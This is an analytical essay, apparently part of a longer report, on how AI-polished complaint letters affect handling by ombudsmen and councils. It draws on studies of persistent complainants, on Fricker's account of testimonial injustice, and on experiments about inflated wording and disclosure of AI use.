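An office that can't follow a letter will usually ask about it. If Ombudsman Western Australia detects AI in a complaint, it might ask the person to clarify it, rewrite it in their own words or try the suggested prompt. These requests are mild and probably helpful, but each exchange takes time. Croydon Council may also write its own concise statement of a long complaint for the person to approve, and it doesn't start timing its formal procedure until it understands the complaint. A more impressive letter could therefore leave the tenant waiting weeks longer for the wet wall to be fixed.

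Other complainants wait longer too. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* (2026) reports that UK public bodies are struggling with longer and more numerous complaints written with AI, without any extra money to deal with them. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for similar surges in 12 countries and found 84 cases in which demand for a service had changed and a reputable source blamed AI. Government officials were among those blaming it in 58 of these cases. In almost all the surges, a language model seemed to write the text while a person did everything else.

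Schmitz and colleagues make clear that their dataset can't show how much of any surge AI caused. They included a case only if an official or another credible source had already attributed it to AI, and officials with a backlog might find AI a convenient explanation. Their distinction between more requests and more complicated requests is more useful here, because a limit on how many complaints each person can send would do nothing about a single 300-page complaint.

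They also point out that the quickest remedies, such as fees, often make services harder for some people to reach. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. If complaint offices charged fees, many of the people who had only just found a way to complain would be the first to give up.

Financial firms in contact with the Financial Ombudsman Service receive long complaints with invented material, which slow their responses, but the service understands that this isn't yet causing most of them significant operational problems. None of this contradicts the US complaint study, in which companies gave relief more often to likely-AI complaints, because a letter can waste a handler's time and still succeed.

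### The warning signs in a difficult letter

Complaint staff had reasons to be wary of certain letters long before chatbots. *Managing unreasonable conduct by a complainant*, a manual from the ombudsman for New South Wales, Australia, lists early warning signs for staff. Many are about behaviour, such as excessive phone calls or veiled threats, but one group is about writing style.

Some of the signs in this group are visual: capitals, underlining, bold type, highlighting, mixed fonts and colours, and notes in the margins. In the language, staff should look out for overused or misplaced legal or medical terms, a format that seems to imitate an official style, very dramatic wording, and writers who refer to themselves in the third person, for instance as "the victim". The remaining signs are repetition of the same issue, copies to various people and organisations, and a great many pages of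 mostly irrelevant material.

The manual says that no single sign on the list is decisive and that the signs don't always lead to unreasonable conduct. Staff should consider whether culture or disability might explain how a person communicates, avoid acting prematurely, and treat the person fairly whatever signs they notice. The NSW Ombudsman also reports that the signs are almost always present when conduct does become a problem. A busy handler could easily misread this as meaning that most people who show the signs become a problem.

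Sending copies of a letter to many people, which seems to have worked on Nixdorf's insurer, may make an ombudsman's staff nervous.

### The study of persistent complainants

Lester, Wilson and colleagues (2004), in *Unusually persistent complainants*, give figures for several of these signs. They asked experienced staff at six Australian ombudsmen's offices to look through their closed cases and pick out people who had pursued a complaint for years, often to their own great detriment. For each one, the staff member also chose as a control the next case on the register with a broadly similar complaint from someone of the same gender and about the same age. The staff filled in the same questionnaire on both and returned 96 valid ones, covering 52 persistent complainants and 44 controls.

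The persistent group had been involved with the office for an average of 35 months, compared with 8.3 months for the controls. Staff also described the two groups' letters very differently. The table's last column shows whether the tenant's inflated letter has each feature.

| Feature of the writing | Persistent group | Controls | Tenant's inflated letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal terms used inappropriately | 42% | 2% | Yes: "wilful negligence" |
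| Medical terms used inappropriately | 19% | 2% | Yes: "chronic respiratory disease" |
| Overly dramatic expressions | 77% | 7% | Yes: "constant fear" |
| Unnecessary repetition | 71% | 11% | Somewhat: it makes much the same accusation three times |
| Rhetorical questions | 56% | 7% | No |
| Multiple capitals | 50% | 9% | No |
| Comments in the margins | 33% | 11% | No |
| Letters of more than 100 pages | 25% | 3% | No |

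Just over half of the persistent complainants had made threats by telephone or in person, and some had threatened staff in writing, while none of the controls had done either. Staff admitted trying to avoid contact with 48% of the persistent group and none of the controls. They felt some rapport or sympathy with 12% of the persistent group, compared with 86% of the controls. A letter that opens with misplaced legal terms might remind a handler of earlier cases like these, even if the manual advises fairness.

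But these figures rest on very few people. Since 2% of 44 is one person, only one control misused legal terms and only one misused medical terms. Lester and colleagues give an odds ratio of 10.2 for misused medical terms, meaning the odds of finding them were about ten times as high in the persistent group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 83.5, so the true difference could be slight or enormous. One more such letter among the controls would have cut the ratio to about 5. The results for dramatic expressions and rhetorical questions are a little more reliable, but each still depends on just three controls.

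The larger problem is that the same people chose the cases and rated them. A staff member who had spent three years on a case, and had perhaps been threatened, was judging whether the complainant's language was "overly dramatic" or their medical terms inappropriate. The history of the case very likely affected the answer. Staff may also have used the style of the letters to decide who counted as unusually persistent, which would make the comparison partly circular. Ratings from people who saw only the letters and didn't know which group each came from would have been far more convincing.

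Someone who dismissed every letter with these features would have turned away many people with a real grievance, even in the study's persistent group, which was chosen for being difficult. The staff thought that 31% of that group had suffered no substantial loss, against 9% of the controls, so about two-thirds of the persistent group had presumably lost something that mattered. They also thought that the organisation that first received the complaint had handled it properly in only about half the cases in each group.

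Lester and colleagues thought the writing could serve as an early warning, because its oddities were usually there from the start. But they called early identification "worse than useless" unless it led to something that helped the complainant, since otherwise it would only stigmatise people. They also acknowledged that their numbers were small, that they had no access to the complainants' own experience, and that they couldn't tell whether these people were a distinct group or the far end of a range.

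### Pal's objection

A Dr Pal objected to the study in a published letter. According to the researchers' reply, Pal defended civil liberties, accused bureaucracies of silencing criticism and compared the study's approach to Stalin's. Pal also seems to have considered many of the reactions normal that the study treated as signs of a problem.

In their reply, the researchers pointed out that they had studied organisations that exist to help complainants and had examined bad handling as the most likely cause of the persistence. They doubted that it is a normal reaction to a grievance to devote all one's time and money to it, or to threaten staff and their families. They also stressed that professionals in the ombudsmen's offices, many of them legally trained, had selected the cases.

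The reply is persuasive about the threats, which would worry anybody. It is weaker on the selection of cases, because what it offers as reassurance is the main flaw in the design. The researchers also insisted that they had carefully avoided the term "querulous paranoia", an old psychiatric label for people consumed by their complaints. But Lester and colleagues open their abstract with that term and ask whether the condition is flourishing in complaints organisations and the courts. The Stalin comparison was silly, but Pal had some grounds for thinking the paper treated complaining as an illness.

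### How closely the tenant's letter fits

The tenant's inflated letter matches the New South Wales list in its technical language, dramatic wording and official style, and arguably in its repetition. It also shows signs from elsewhere in the manual, since "I demand immediate remediation" is a forceful instruction about how to deal with the issue and "wilful negligence" attributes bad motives to the council. The manual also lists providing false information as a sign. If a handler rings to ask who diagnosed the chronic respiratory disease, the tenant has to admit that nobody did, and the handler may then be less likely to believe the tenant about the wall.

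The tenant's own draft shows almost none of this. It rambles a bit, but it has no legal terms or demands, and its only accusation is that nobody had rung back. By rewriting it, the assistant made an apparently ordinary tenant with a damp wall look more like someone the office might dread hearing from.

This won't be true of everyone. Some people's rough drafts are full of capitals, underlining, insults and repeated points, and an assistant would probably remove most of these. A clear edit could make such a person look much less like a persistent complainant. Even an inflated edit might replace those warning signs with different ones, such as the phrase "statutory obligations", and it isn't known which kind does more damage.

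An experienced handler might also notice differences between these letters and a chatbot's. Staff found parts of the letters from 42% of the persistent group unintelligible, whereas a chatbot's sentences are nearly always grammatical, even when they convey little. A handler who has read the Ombudsman Western Australia guideline also has a more innocent explanation for the legal language, which is that the person used ChatGPT. As more handlers learn to think of that first, the signs should become less useful for identifying persistent complainants, and the resemblance should do less harm.

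Rhondda Cynon Taf Council, in Wales, already has a rule that lists excessive or repetitive use of AI-generated communications as an example of unreasonable behaviour when it stops the council from making progress on an issue. The rule concerns the amount of correspondence and its effect on the council's work, so a single inflated letter shouldn't fall under it. But someone who has a chatbot answer every email from the council, at length and within minutes, could soon fall under the rule without feeling unreasonable.

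### Whether these complaints fail more often

Several offices state that using AI doesn't count against anyone. Ombudsman Western Australia advises agencies that AI use makes no difference as long as they can understand the problem. Stockport NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospital services in the north of England, promises not to reject complaints or treat them differently because of AI, although it often finds a simple account more helpful than a document full of legal or clinical terms. Croydon Council says it considers all complaints equally on merit, and Bradford makes a similar promise. A handler might sincerely follow these policies and still be a little slower to believe a letter that sounds like a threat.

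The obvious check would be to compare how often offices uphold AI-written and other complaints, but none of these offices appears to have published such figures. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* reports that its overall uphold rate fell from 34% in 2024/25 to 30% in 2025/26, but doesn't separate out AI-assisted cases. The fall isn't evidence that AI hurts complaints, because the mix of complaints changed a great deal over the same period. Credit card complaints, for example, dropped from 60,400 to 22,800.

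The closest evidence comes from schools, and it is weak. Nearly all the school leaders who spoke to Schools Week said that complaints generated with AI were not upheld. One headteacher spent hours on a four-page letter and found nothing of substance in it. The letter accused the school of breaching human rights after a teacher put tape over a child's verruca for gymnastics. But the article doesn't give the number of AI-generated complaints, or the share upheld among those parents wrote themselves. The leaders were also describing complaints about their own schools, and probably remembered the most aggravating letters best.

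Even a properly measured gap in success rates between AI-assisted and other complaints wouldn't prove that handlers distrust polish. New Zealand's insurance scheme suspects that some people complain because an AI tool predicted they would win. If so, AI-assisted complaints will fail more often even when staff read them fairly, because more of them are weak.

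## The case against the reader: is discounting a polished complaint a testimonial injustice?

A handler who reads a weak complaint fairly and rejects it does nothing wrong, even if a chatbot wrote it. The charge against readers is that they believe people less because of how their complaints sound. Suppose a tenant reports a wet wall, and the handler believes the tenant a little less because the letter sounds like a machine, or like somebody who enjoys a fight. If the wall is wet, the tenant loses out, but whether the handler has also wronged the tenant depends on why the handler's belief dropped.

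### When disbelief is an injustice

Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, starts from a simple duty. Listeners should believe people as far as the evidence suggests that they are telling the truth. Someone suffers a testimonial injustice when:

1. a listener gives them less credibility than the evidence supports, which is called a credibility deficit
2. prejudice causes the deficit, and in the central case it is prejudice about the speaker's social identity, such as their race, class or gender
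3. the deficit wrongs them as a knower, meaning somebody who can pass on knowledge to other people.

The main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in 1935. Tom Robinson, a black man, stands trial for raping a white girl. The defence shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely find him guilty, because prejudice has shaped how they hear him. Jurors like these could sincerely promise to treat every witness equally and still be prejudiced, and so could complaint handlers.

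Many low opinions of somebody's word don't qualify. In another of Fricker's examples, an ethicist looks up an academic online, wrongly concludes that he is a medic, and gives too little weight to his views on moral philosophy. This is an innocent error. If the ethicist had searched carelessly it would be a stupid mistake, but still not a testimonial injustice, because there would be nothing ethically bad about it. (Fricker accepts that this is largely a point about terminology, and that other people might call it a weak form of testimonial injustice.)

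Fricker's example of journal referees is closer to AI-polished complaints. The referees have a dogmatic prejudice against a certain research method, so they give too little credit to anyone who uses it. Fricker counts this as a testimonial injustice, although it has nothing to do with race, class or gender. She calls it "incidental" because the prejudice harms the researchers only in this one setting. A "systematic" injustice comes from a prejudice that follows people through work, education, the courts and other parts of life. Incidental injustices can still ruin a life if they recur in something that matters enough to the person.

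### Why people reach for official language

Carel and Kidd (2014), in *Epistemic injustice in healthcare*, apply these ideas to patients, arguing that clinicians give less weight to an account that isn't in the accepted language of medicine. They add that some patients feel they ought to use medical terms despite knowing they aren't good at it. One physician told them that patients "say a lot of irrelevant things", such as that their elbow hurts when they eat lettuce. A patient who suspects that the doctor is listening in this way has an obvious reason to ask a chatbot for medical terms, such as "dyspnoea" for breathlessness.

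Carel and Kidd also describe a vicious circle. If doctors dismiss what a patient tells them, the patient may get upset and start to doubt themselves. Their next account is then more emotional, which confirms the doctors' low opinion. Something similar could easily happen to people who complain, because many who write to an ombudsman have already tried plain words at least once without success.

Plainly worded complaints sometimes fail. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, use the example of Flint, Michigan, where residents reported discoloured tap water that smelled of sewage after the city switched its supply to a polluted river. The authorities repeatedly dismissed them until academics found alarmingly high levels of lead. The residents had reported what they could see and smell, which is what complaint offices now ask for. Grander wording would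 probably have made little difference, because the measurements seem to have changed things, and a chatbot can't take those.

*Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, by the philosopher Kristie Dotson (2011), studies how listeners silence members of oppressed groups and looks more closely at how expected disbelief changes what people say. Testimonial quieting happens "when an audience fails to identify a speaker as a knower", according to a definition quoted in The Feminist Wire's interview with her. Pal's objection that studying persistent complainants could help silence critics sounds like a worry about quieting.

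In testimonial smothering, speakers leave out of their own testimony whatever they think the audience can't handle properly. Warman (2021), in *Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts*, uses the concept to help explain why people don't tell clinicians about violence at home. It has three conditions: a misunderstanding would probably have serious consequences for the speaker, the audience has already shown that it can't deal competently with this kind of testimony, and a harmful sort of ignorance causes that failure.

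Carel and Kidd give an example of the necessary danger. In a 2011 documentary, families of children with ME/CFS, an illness involving fatigue and pain whose physical basis many doctors have doubted, said that professionals turned against them and suspected them of harming the child. In extreme cases, the authorities took children away. A parent who knows about such cases might well leave the worst days out of a complaint, or have an AI assistant describe them in bland, safe terms.

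The tenant's inflated letter is also missing details, including the "I don't know" and the four better days at the sister's. This isn't smothering in Dotson's sense, because an assistant cut them, perhaps without the tenant noticing, and they weren't dangerous to include. But the reader still lacks just as much information.

### When a learned word helps

Official language can be a disguise, but it can also give people a word they badly need. Carel and Kidd also discuss hermeneutical injustice, in which a gap in a society's shared concepts leaves people unable to understand or explain what has happened to them. The standard example is Carmita Wood, who left her job in Cornell University's department of nuclear physics in the mid-1970s because a professor was sexually harassing her. When she applied for unemployment insurance, the term "sexual harassment" wasn't yet in use. She wrote that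 she had quit for "personal reasons", and the office refused her claim.

Wood was filling in a form for a government office, and the term "sexual harassment" would have helped her more than polished prose. An assistant that supplies such a term helps someone in her position, and Kay and colleagues include this among the ways AI could make things fairer. They also warn that a model may itself lack the concepts to understand marginalised people's experiences, in which case it would presumably supply the wrong term just as fluently.

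Strictly speaking, most complainants who learn a term from a chatbot were never victims of hermeneutical injustice, because the term already existed and the official knew it. Only the complainant didn't. Learning the term can still be very useful. If a tenant learns that housing officers call a wet wall "disrepair", their letter may reach the right team sooner.

One way to tell a useful term from pseudo-clinical wording is to ask the person what they mean by it. Wood could have explained "sexual harassment" by describing what the professor did, and the tenant can explain "disrepair" by pointing at the wall. "Chronic respiratory disease" fails this test because the tenant can only describe getting out of breath on the stairs, which might have another cause. If a letter includes both the term and the description, the reader can check one against the other.

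### An injustice or just a mistake?

Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, think that most charges of testimonial injustice against psychiatrists are unfounded. They accept that a doctor who disregards a patient's pain because of race or gender commits an injustice, and that such biases in diagnosis and treatment are well documented. But they argue that a psychiatric diagnosis, unlike race or gender, can affect how reliable somebody is, so a doctor who takes it into account isn't necessarily prejudiced.

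They discuss a woman with psychosis whose doctors wrongly dismissed as a delusion her fear that her partner would leave her, and ask whether this was "a moral wrong or just a mistake". They also think doctors sometimes have a duty to doubt what a patient says. Suppose a depressed patient denies any recent suicide attempt, but has a nearly toxic level of paracetamol in his blood and marks around his neck. A doctor who took his word for it could endanger his life.

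Their description of how psychiatrists handle an improbable story is also useful for complaints. If a patient claims to be Elon Musk's adult son, the staff start out doubtful, then interview him several times, contact his relatives and read his earlier records, becoming more or less confident as they check. By that standard, a handler who rings the tenant to ask who diagnosed the chronic respiratory disease is doing the job properly.

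This defence is much weaker when nobody checks the first impression. A hospital that has admitted a patient will see him again tomorrow, whereas a complaint officer with a hundred open cases might read a letter once and close the file on that impression alone.

In *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025) object that research on patients relies on individual cases. They found no study measuring how common epistemic injustice is in medicine, and they regard the claim that clinicians discount non-medical language as an untested hypothesis.

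Nielsen and colleagues also reinterpret the scene that opens Carel and Kidd's paper, in which a doctor is stitching a woman who has just given birth. When she says it really hurts and asks about anaesthetic, he replies that there is no need because he has nearly finished. They point out that if the doctor had only one stitch left, a local anaesthetic would have meant at least two more needle pricks. He should have explained this to her, but he may well have believed that she was in pain.

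Nielsen and colleagues are right about the evidence. If doctors don't discount plain words, the tenant has much less reason to replace "out of breath" with "dyspnoea". But their theory is too strict, because it makes identity prejudice a condition of every testimonial injustice, whereas Fricker requires it only in the central case. Under their condition, the journal referees would not have committed a testimonial injustice.

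Kious and colleagues conclude that the concept adds little to ordinary standards of good practice. Kidd, Spencer and Harris (2023) reject this in *Epistemic Injustice Should Matter to Psychiatrists*. Even if existing standards already forbid the same conduct, one reason to keep the concept is that prejudiced mistakes keep happening to the same people, and an office that corrects its errors one file at a time could easily miss the pattern.

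### Doubting the content, the style or the tool

A handler who finds that a letter cites a law that doesn't exist should believe its legal argument less. That isn't a credibility deficit, because the handler is following the evidence. It's harder to know how far the doubt should spread. If the tenant made up the law, that is good evidence against the tenant's honesty. But if a chatbot made it up, the tenant's main fault was trusting the chatbot, and the tenant still knows just as much about the wet wall. So a handler who stops believing the wall is wet because of the fake law has probably gone too far. The handler's error may still be innocent, or it may be careless if the office has already warned its staff about invented laws.

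The invented diagnosis is more awkward for the tenant, who has sent a false statement about their health under their own name. People ought to read what they sign. A handler can reasonably wait to accept the other medical claims until somebody has checked them, but should remember that a small change of meaning is easy to miss in a heavily reworded letter.

When a complaint is unclear, the handler often doesn't disbelieve it, because they can't tell what it claims. Carel and Kidd imagine a just physician who can't follow a patient's emotional account and blames their own lack of training, not the patient. That attitude is admirable towards somebody in distress, but it helps less with a phrase like "repeated efforts to engage with your department", because no training would let a reader recover the tenant's three dates from it.

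Style is more like an accent, which Fricker points out can indicate a speaker's class, region or education. Listeners often give a speaker more or less credibility because of it. The effect is usually small, but sometimes it turns belief into disbelief. Spelling and grammar probably have much the same effect on paper. If a handler doubts a badly spelled letter because they look down on people who left school early, the writer suffers the central kind of testimonial injustice. A clear edit would protect the writer from this handler, though whether assistants should adapt to prejudiced readers is a separate question.

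An inflated letter may provoke a different sort of class prejudice. Fricker recalls a time when an English gentleman might accuse a working-class man of "impudence" for addressing him too familiarly. Perhaps some complaint handlers accept "your statutory obligations" from a solicitor but find it presumptuous from a tenant. Their reason may be innocent, since solicitors are more likely to use the phrase correctly. Their reaction would look more like prejudice if they still objected to the phrase when the tenant used it correctly.

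Many readers dislike pompous prose, whoever writes it. If that dislike makes them believe the facts less, it resembles the referees' prejudice against a research method, and the injustice is incidental. There is no injustice if the prose only annoys them.

Polish can also get people more credibility than they deserve. Fricker doesn't normally count this as a testimonial injustice, and notes that credibility isn't generally in short supply, so believing one person too much needn't mean believing another too little. But the people involved in a complaint often do compete for belief, because an investigator has limited time and can't believe both a tenant and a landlord who contradict each other. Fricker describes Robinson's trial as a "zero-sum contest" for much the same reason. If the landlord's agent gets too much credibility for writing beautifully, the tenant is believed less than they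 deserve. This is a decent argument for helping the tenant with the writing.

The referees are the best comparison for suspected AI use. A reader has some grounds for caution, because AI assistants change what people say. A handler who suspects a chatbot helped write a complaint can reasonably put less weight on exact wording, such as "throughout my home", until the tenant confirms it.

That is only a doubt about the words. To justify doubting the person, a handler would need evidence that people who use assistants are less honest than other complainants, or know less about their own problems, and the offices that object to AI letters haven't offered any. A handler who assumes either without evidence treats complainants the way the referees treat researchers. This harms everyone who used an assistant, including those who only wanted help with their grammar.

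Discounting polished complaints may do more harm to disabled people and people who write in a second language, because they may use AI assistants more than others do. The evidence for this is thin. The US complaint data link AI use to language only by area, not for individuals, and the ombudsmen and schools that mention benefits for disabled people or weak writers give no numbers.

If disabled people do use AI assistants more than others, a handler who distrusts all AI letters equally would wrongly disbelieve them more often, even without holding any particular view about disabled people. This resembles what lawyers call indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everybody puts one group at a particular disadvantage. It falls outside Fricker's central case of testimonial injustice because prejudice about identity doesn't cause the credibility deficit. The distinction may make no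 difference to the complainant, but it affects the remedy. If the handler's attitude to chatbots is what needs to change, training about disability wouldn't solve the problem.

Identity can also influence which letters a handler suspects. A handler might receive two identical, flawless letters, one from a retired headteacher and the other from somebody with a foreign-looking name. If the handler assumes that a machine wrote only the second letter, and believes it less, the writer's apparent identity has directly caused the credibility deficit. Even if people who learned English later in life are more likely to use an AI assistant, that justifies only a guess about who wrote the sentences, and gives the handler no reason to doubt the writer's claim that the wall is wet. An experiment with identical letters and different names could show how often handlers believe a letter less because of the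 name on it.

### What legal language still reveals

A handler might defend giving a complaint less credence because of its style as reasonable, since misused legal terms were much more common among the persistent complainants in the Australian ombudsman study. This argument depends on what proportion of letters with such terms come from persistent complainants, and AI assistants may have changed that proportion a great deal.

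Lester and colleagues found the terms among 42% of the persistent group and 2% of the controls. The calculation also needs two assumed figures: 1 complainant in 100 is unusually persistent, and assistants now add misused legal terms to 30% of the letters that would otherwise have had none. Among 10,000 complainants who send one letter each, 100 would then be persistent and 9,900 would not.

| | Without assistants | With assistants |
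|---|---|---|
| Persistent complainants whose letters misuse legal terms | 42 | 59 |
| Other complainants whose letters misuse legal terms | 198 | 3,109 |
| All letters that misuse legal terms | 240 | 3,168 |
| Chance that such a letter comes from a persistent complainant | 17.5% | 1.9% |

The 17.5% is 42 divided by 240. With assistants, 30% of the 58 persistent complainants who would have avoided the terms now use them, which adds about 17 letters. The same 30% of the other 9,702 complainants adds about 2,911. The rate is the same for both groups, but the second is so much larger that its added letters make the terms a much weaker sign of a persistent complainant. The terms used to be 21 times as common among persistent complainants as among everyone else, and are now less than twice as common.

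Assistants would still weaken the sign badly if they added legal terms much less often. The chance would be 3.9% if they did so in 10% of cases, and 6.2% if they did so in 5%. Even if persistent complainants asked for more aggressive letters, so that assistants added the terms to 60% of theirs and 30% of everyone else's, the chance would rise only from 1.9% to 2.4%.

Assistants don't change what a reader can infer from a letter without legal terms. About 0.6% of such letters come from persistent complainants whether or not people use assistants, because assistants add legal terms to the same share of otherwise term-free letters from persistent complainants as from everyone else.

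These figures are much less precise than they look. The 2% is a single person, and if there had been two, the 17.5% would have roughly halved. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 4 to 246. The 42% is also a share of people, not letters. Since 60% of the persistent group sent more than ten letters, compared with 9% of the controls, the share of the persistent group's letters that misuse legal terms is presumably lower than 42%, and 17.5% is probably too high for a first letter. The results also depend heavily on how common persistent people are assumed to be. If they are 1 in 1,000, the two percentages become 2.1% and 0.2%.

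Whatever the right figures are, they only indicate who is likely to be persistent, and a persistent complainant can be telling the truth. Even without AI assistants, ordinary complainants would have written more than four in five of the letters with misused legal terms. Misused legal terms were therefore never a good reason to disbelieve anyone, though they might have been a reason to expect a long correspondence.

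Some handlers learned to be wary of legal language when it was rarer, and may not have noticed how common it has become. That would be an innocent error, or at worst a careless one. It is harder to excuse once their office has explained that chatbots write this way for everyone. A handler who then still treats the tenant as a likely troublemaker probably has some other reason for wanting to.

### What overloaded staff can fairly do

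A natural defence of readers is that they can't investigate every letter from scratch. An officer with a backlog has to use some shortcut, and style is quick to judge. Fricker accepts that listeners need stereotypes as shortcuts, and thinks using one can be entirely proper, depending on the stereotype. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* similarly argues that doctors couldn't diagnose anything without reliable generalisations about illnesses.

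But a shortcut has to be reliable and save time. On the assumptions in the table, before AI assistants, an office that gave extra scrutiny to every letter with misused legal terms would have picked out 240 letters in 10,000, roughly one in six of them from a persistent complainant. With assistants, it would pick out 3,168, one in 53 of them from a persistent complainant. Staff would do 13 times as much extra work to find 17 more persistent complainants. An overloaded office should abandon this shortcut even if it has no interest in fairness.

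A better approach is to skim the letter for what happened, when it happened and what the person wants, and to ignore the adjectives. This takes about as long as judging the style. If the letter leaves those details out, a short phone call to ask the tenant which repair failed will probably tell the reader more than rereading the letter. Skimming for dates puts some people at a disadvantage, such as those with memory problems, but the phone call should help them too.

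Offices also don't need to guess from the prose who will be persistent. Lester and colleagues suggest giving complainants a fuller explanation at the start of what the process can and can't provide, because the persistent group often wanted vindication or retribution that complaints organisations can't deliver. An office could give everyone that explanation with little effort, and ordinary complainants might find it useful too.

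Carel and Kidd blame the structure of healthcare more than individual staff, many of whom would like more time to listen. They criticise feedback forms that consist of yes/no questions or leave too little space to describe an event. Their model of good practice is Kingston General Hospital in Ontario, which put patient advisers on its key committees and either consults a patient on every decision or explains why it didn't. A complaint office could test its forms with a few complainants. A form with spaces for the events, the dates and the desired outcome, and a note that legal terms won't help, would give people much less reason to inflate their letters.

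Fairness doesn't require anyone to believe everything they read. Kious and colleagues worry that psychiatrists who are afraid of seeming unjust will act as though they believe whatever patients tell them, and a council with the same fear could make the same mistake. This wouldn't help the tenant, because a handler who politely accepted the claim of chronic respiratory disease might record it as a fact, and then nobody would ask whether something other than the mould was causing the breathlessness.

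## Which features change a reader's judgement: clarity, inflated wording, length or suspected AI use

AI polishing can help one person and damage another because it can change a letter in several ways. It may make the letter clearer, longer or more inflated, and it may make the reader suspect that AI wrote it. A complaint handler could easily like a letter's clarity and still resent the suspected use of AI. Experiments that vary one feature at a time can separate these reactions, but few of them use complaints.

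### Clearer writing, when nobody suspects AI

In the US complaint experiments, readers who didn't know that ChatGPT had edited a complaint were somewhat more willing to offer money in response to the edited version. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for paragraphs on political questions. In that study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version of each paragraph, which the writer could correct. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs with no mention of AI.

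On 100-point scales, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative, and their writers 7.8 points more confident. Readers also tended to think that the writers had more education and higher incomes, and were more likely to take them for native English speakers. Confidence ratings rose by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had scored near the bottom of the range for confidence, but by only 2.6 points for those near the top.

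Some models received only a rating or a few bullet points from the writer, so not all of this was editing. The average change across 20 scales was 6.0 points when a model had the whole paragraph and an instruction to improve it, compared with 10.5 when it had only a rating. So the kind of help the tenant in the damp flat wants still changes how a writer comes across, but by less than the headline figures.

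Röttger and colleagues also tested trust with real money. They gave 802 new readers 20p for each of four paragraphs and let them pass any of it to the writer. The writer would get three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers passed on 1.56p more when AI had helped with the writing. The increase was 0.58p where AI had only slightly changed the impression a writer made and 2.49p where it had changed it a lot.

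This pattern suggests that readers don't reward fidelity to the original. Poor originals may explain some of it, since AI changed impressions more when the person's own writing was weaker, and making a muddled paragraph clear counts as a large change. But the AI versions also made people's opinions seem more extreme, which most writers said they didn't want.

The readers also had no way to check what they read, because they were judging opinions, which can't be checked against repair records as a tenant's complaint can. If an AI assistant changes "might be the mould" to "as a direct result", the tenant may well seem more trustworthy until somebody calls to ask how they know.

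### Needlessly long words

*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports the best-known experiments on inflated vocabulary. Before running them, Oppenheimer surveyed 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

In the first experiment, Oppenheimer took extracts from personal statements for graduate study and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. He also made a milder version by replacing only every third one. Each student read one version, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence in the decision, which gave a score from −7 to 7. The original extracts averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and the fully inflated ones −2.1.

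Clumsy synonyms might explain that result, so the next two experiments used different methods. One compared two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. The other replaced long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. If mechanical replacement were the problem, this should have made the abstract worse, but readers thought its author was more intelligent.

| What made one version harder to read | Readers | Author's intelligence, easier version (1–7) | Author's intelligence, harder version (1–7) |
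|---|---|---|---|
| A more complex translation, with Descartes named | 39 in both rows together | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| A more complex translation, with no author named | | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Long words in a sociology abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| A hard-to-read font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| A printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Oppenheimer attributes the effect to processing fluency, which is how easily a reader takes in a text. Long words make reading harder, and readers partly blame the author. The font experiment supports this, because a bad font lowered the ratings without changing a word. Low toner, however, raised the ratings. Oppenheimer thinks readers could see why the page was hard to read and overcorrected for it.

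A handler who recognises a chatbot's vocabulary might make a similar allowance. The comparison isn't perfect, because the tenant chose to use the chatbot, whereas applicants don't choose to run out of printer toner.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's reputation might suggest. Oppenheimer describes the difference between the three versions in the first experiment as significant at the usual 5% level, but the reported test result (F = 2.46) implies that chance alone would produce differences this large about 9% of the time. For a test of a steady decline across the versions, the figure is about 4%. The translation and font results pass the 5% threshold only if differences in the unexpected direction don't count, and the sociology result is almost exactly at that threshold. Effects like these often shrink when researchers repeat a study with more people, so the findings need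 a direct replication, but there doesn't seem to be one.

Oppenheimer also warns that experts may find jargon easy to read and may take its absence as the mark of an outsider. A housing officer, for example, presumably reads "disrepair" as quickly as "wet wall". The students were also judging intelligence or suitability for a degree, whereas a council has to decide whether to believe the tenant.

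These experiments are therefore modest evidence that "proliferate" helps the tenant less than "has gone mouldy". They only swapped synonyms, so they don't test the more serious changes in the inflated letter, which invented a lung disease and deleted the date of a repair visit.

### Length

The measured effects of length come from short texts. In the US complaint experiments, editing helped less when the edited complaints stayed about as long as the originals, though length may not have been the reason. Röttger and colleagues told the models to keep full paragraphs the same length, and readers still formed a different impression of the writers, so an assistant can have an effect without adding words.

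When complaint staff describe long complaints, they usually mean submissions of 58, 200 or 300 pages, which take time to handle even if the handler believes every page. Nothing in these reports suggests that a 400-word complaint does worse than a 200-word one, and the longer one might do better if it contains the dates.

Word count is a poor guide to how quickly a complaint can be read. The clear edit of the tenant's letter has 123 words and the inflated edit has 88, because the clear edit keeps the details. A handler would probably still read the clear edit faster.

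### When people know that AI helped

Studies of AI disclosure usually keep the work the same and change only what people are told about how it was made. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 such experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants consistently trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Trust fell by 16%, 18% and 20% in three of the settings, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

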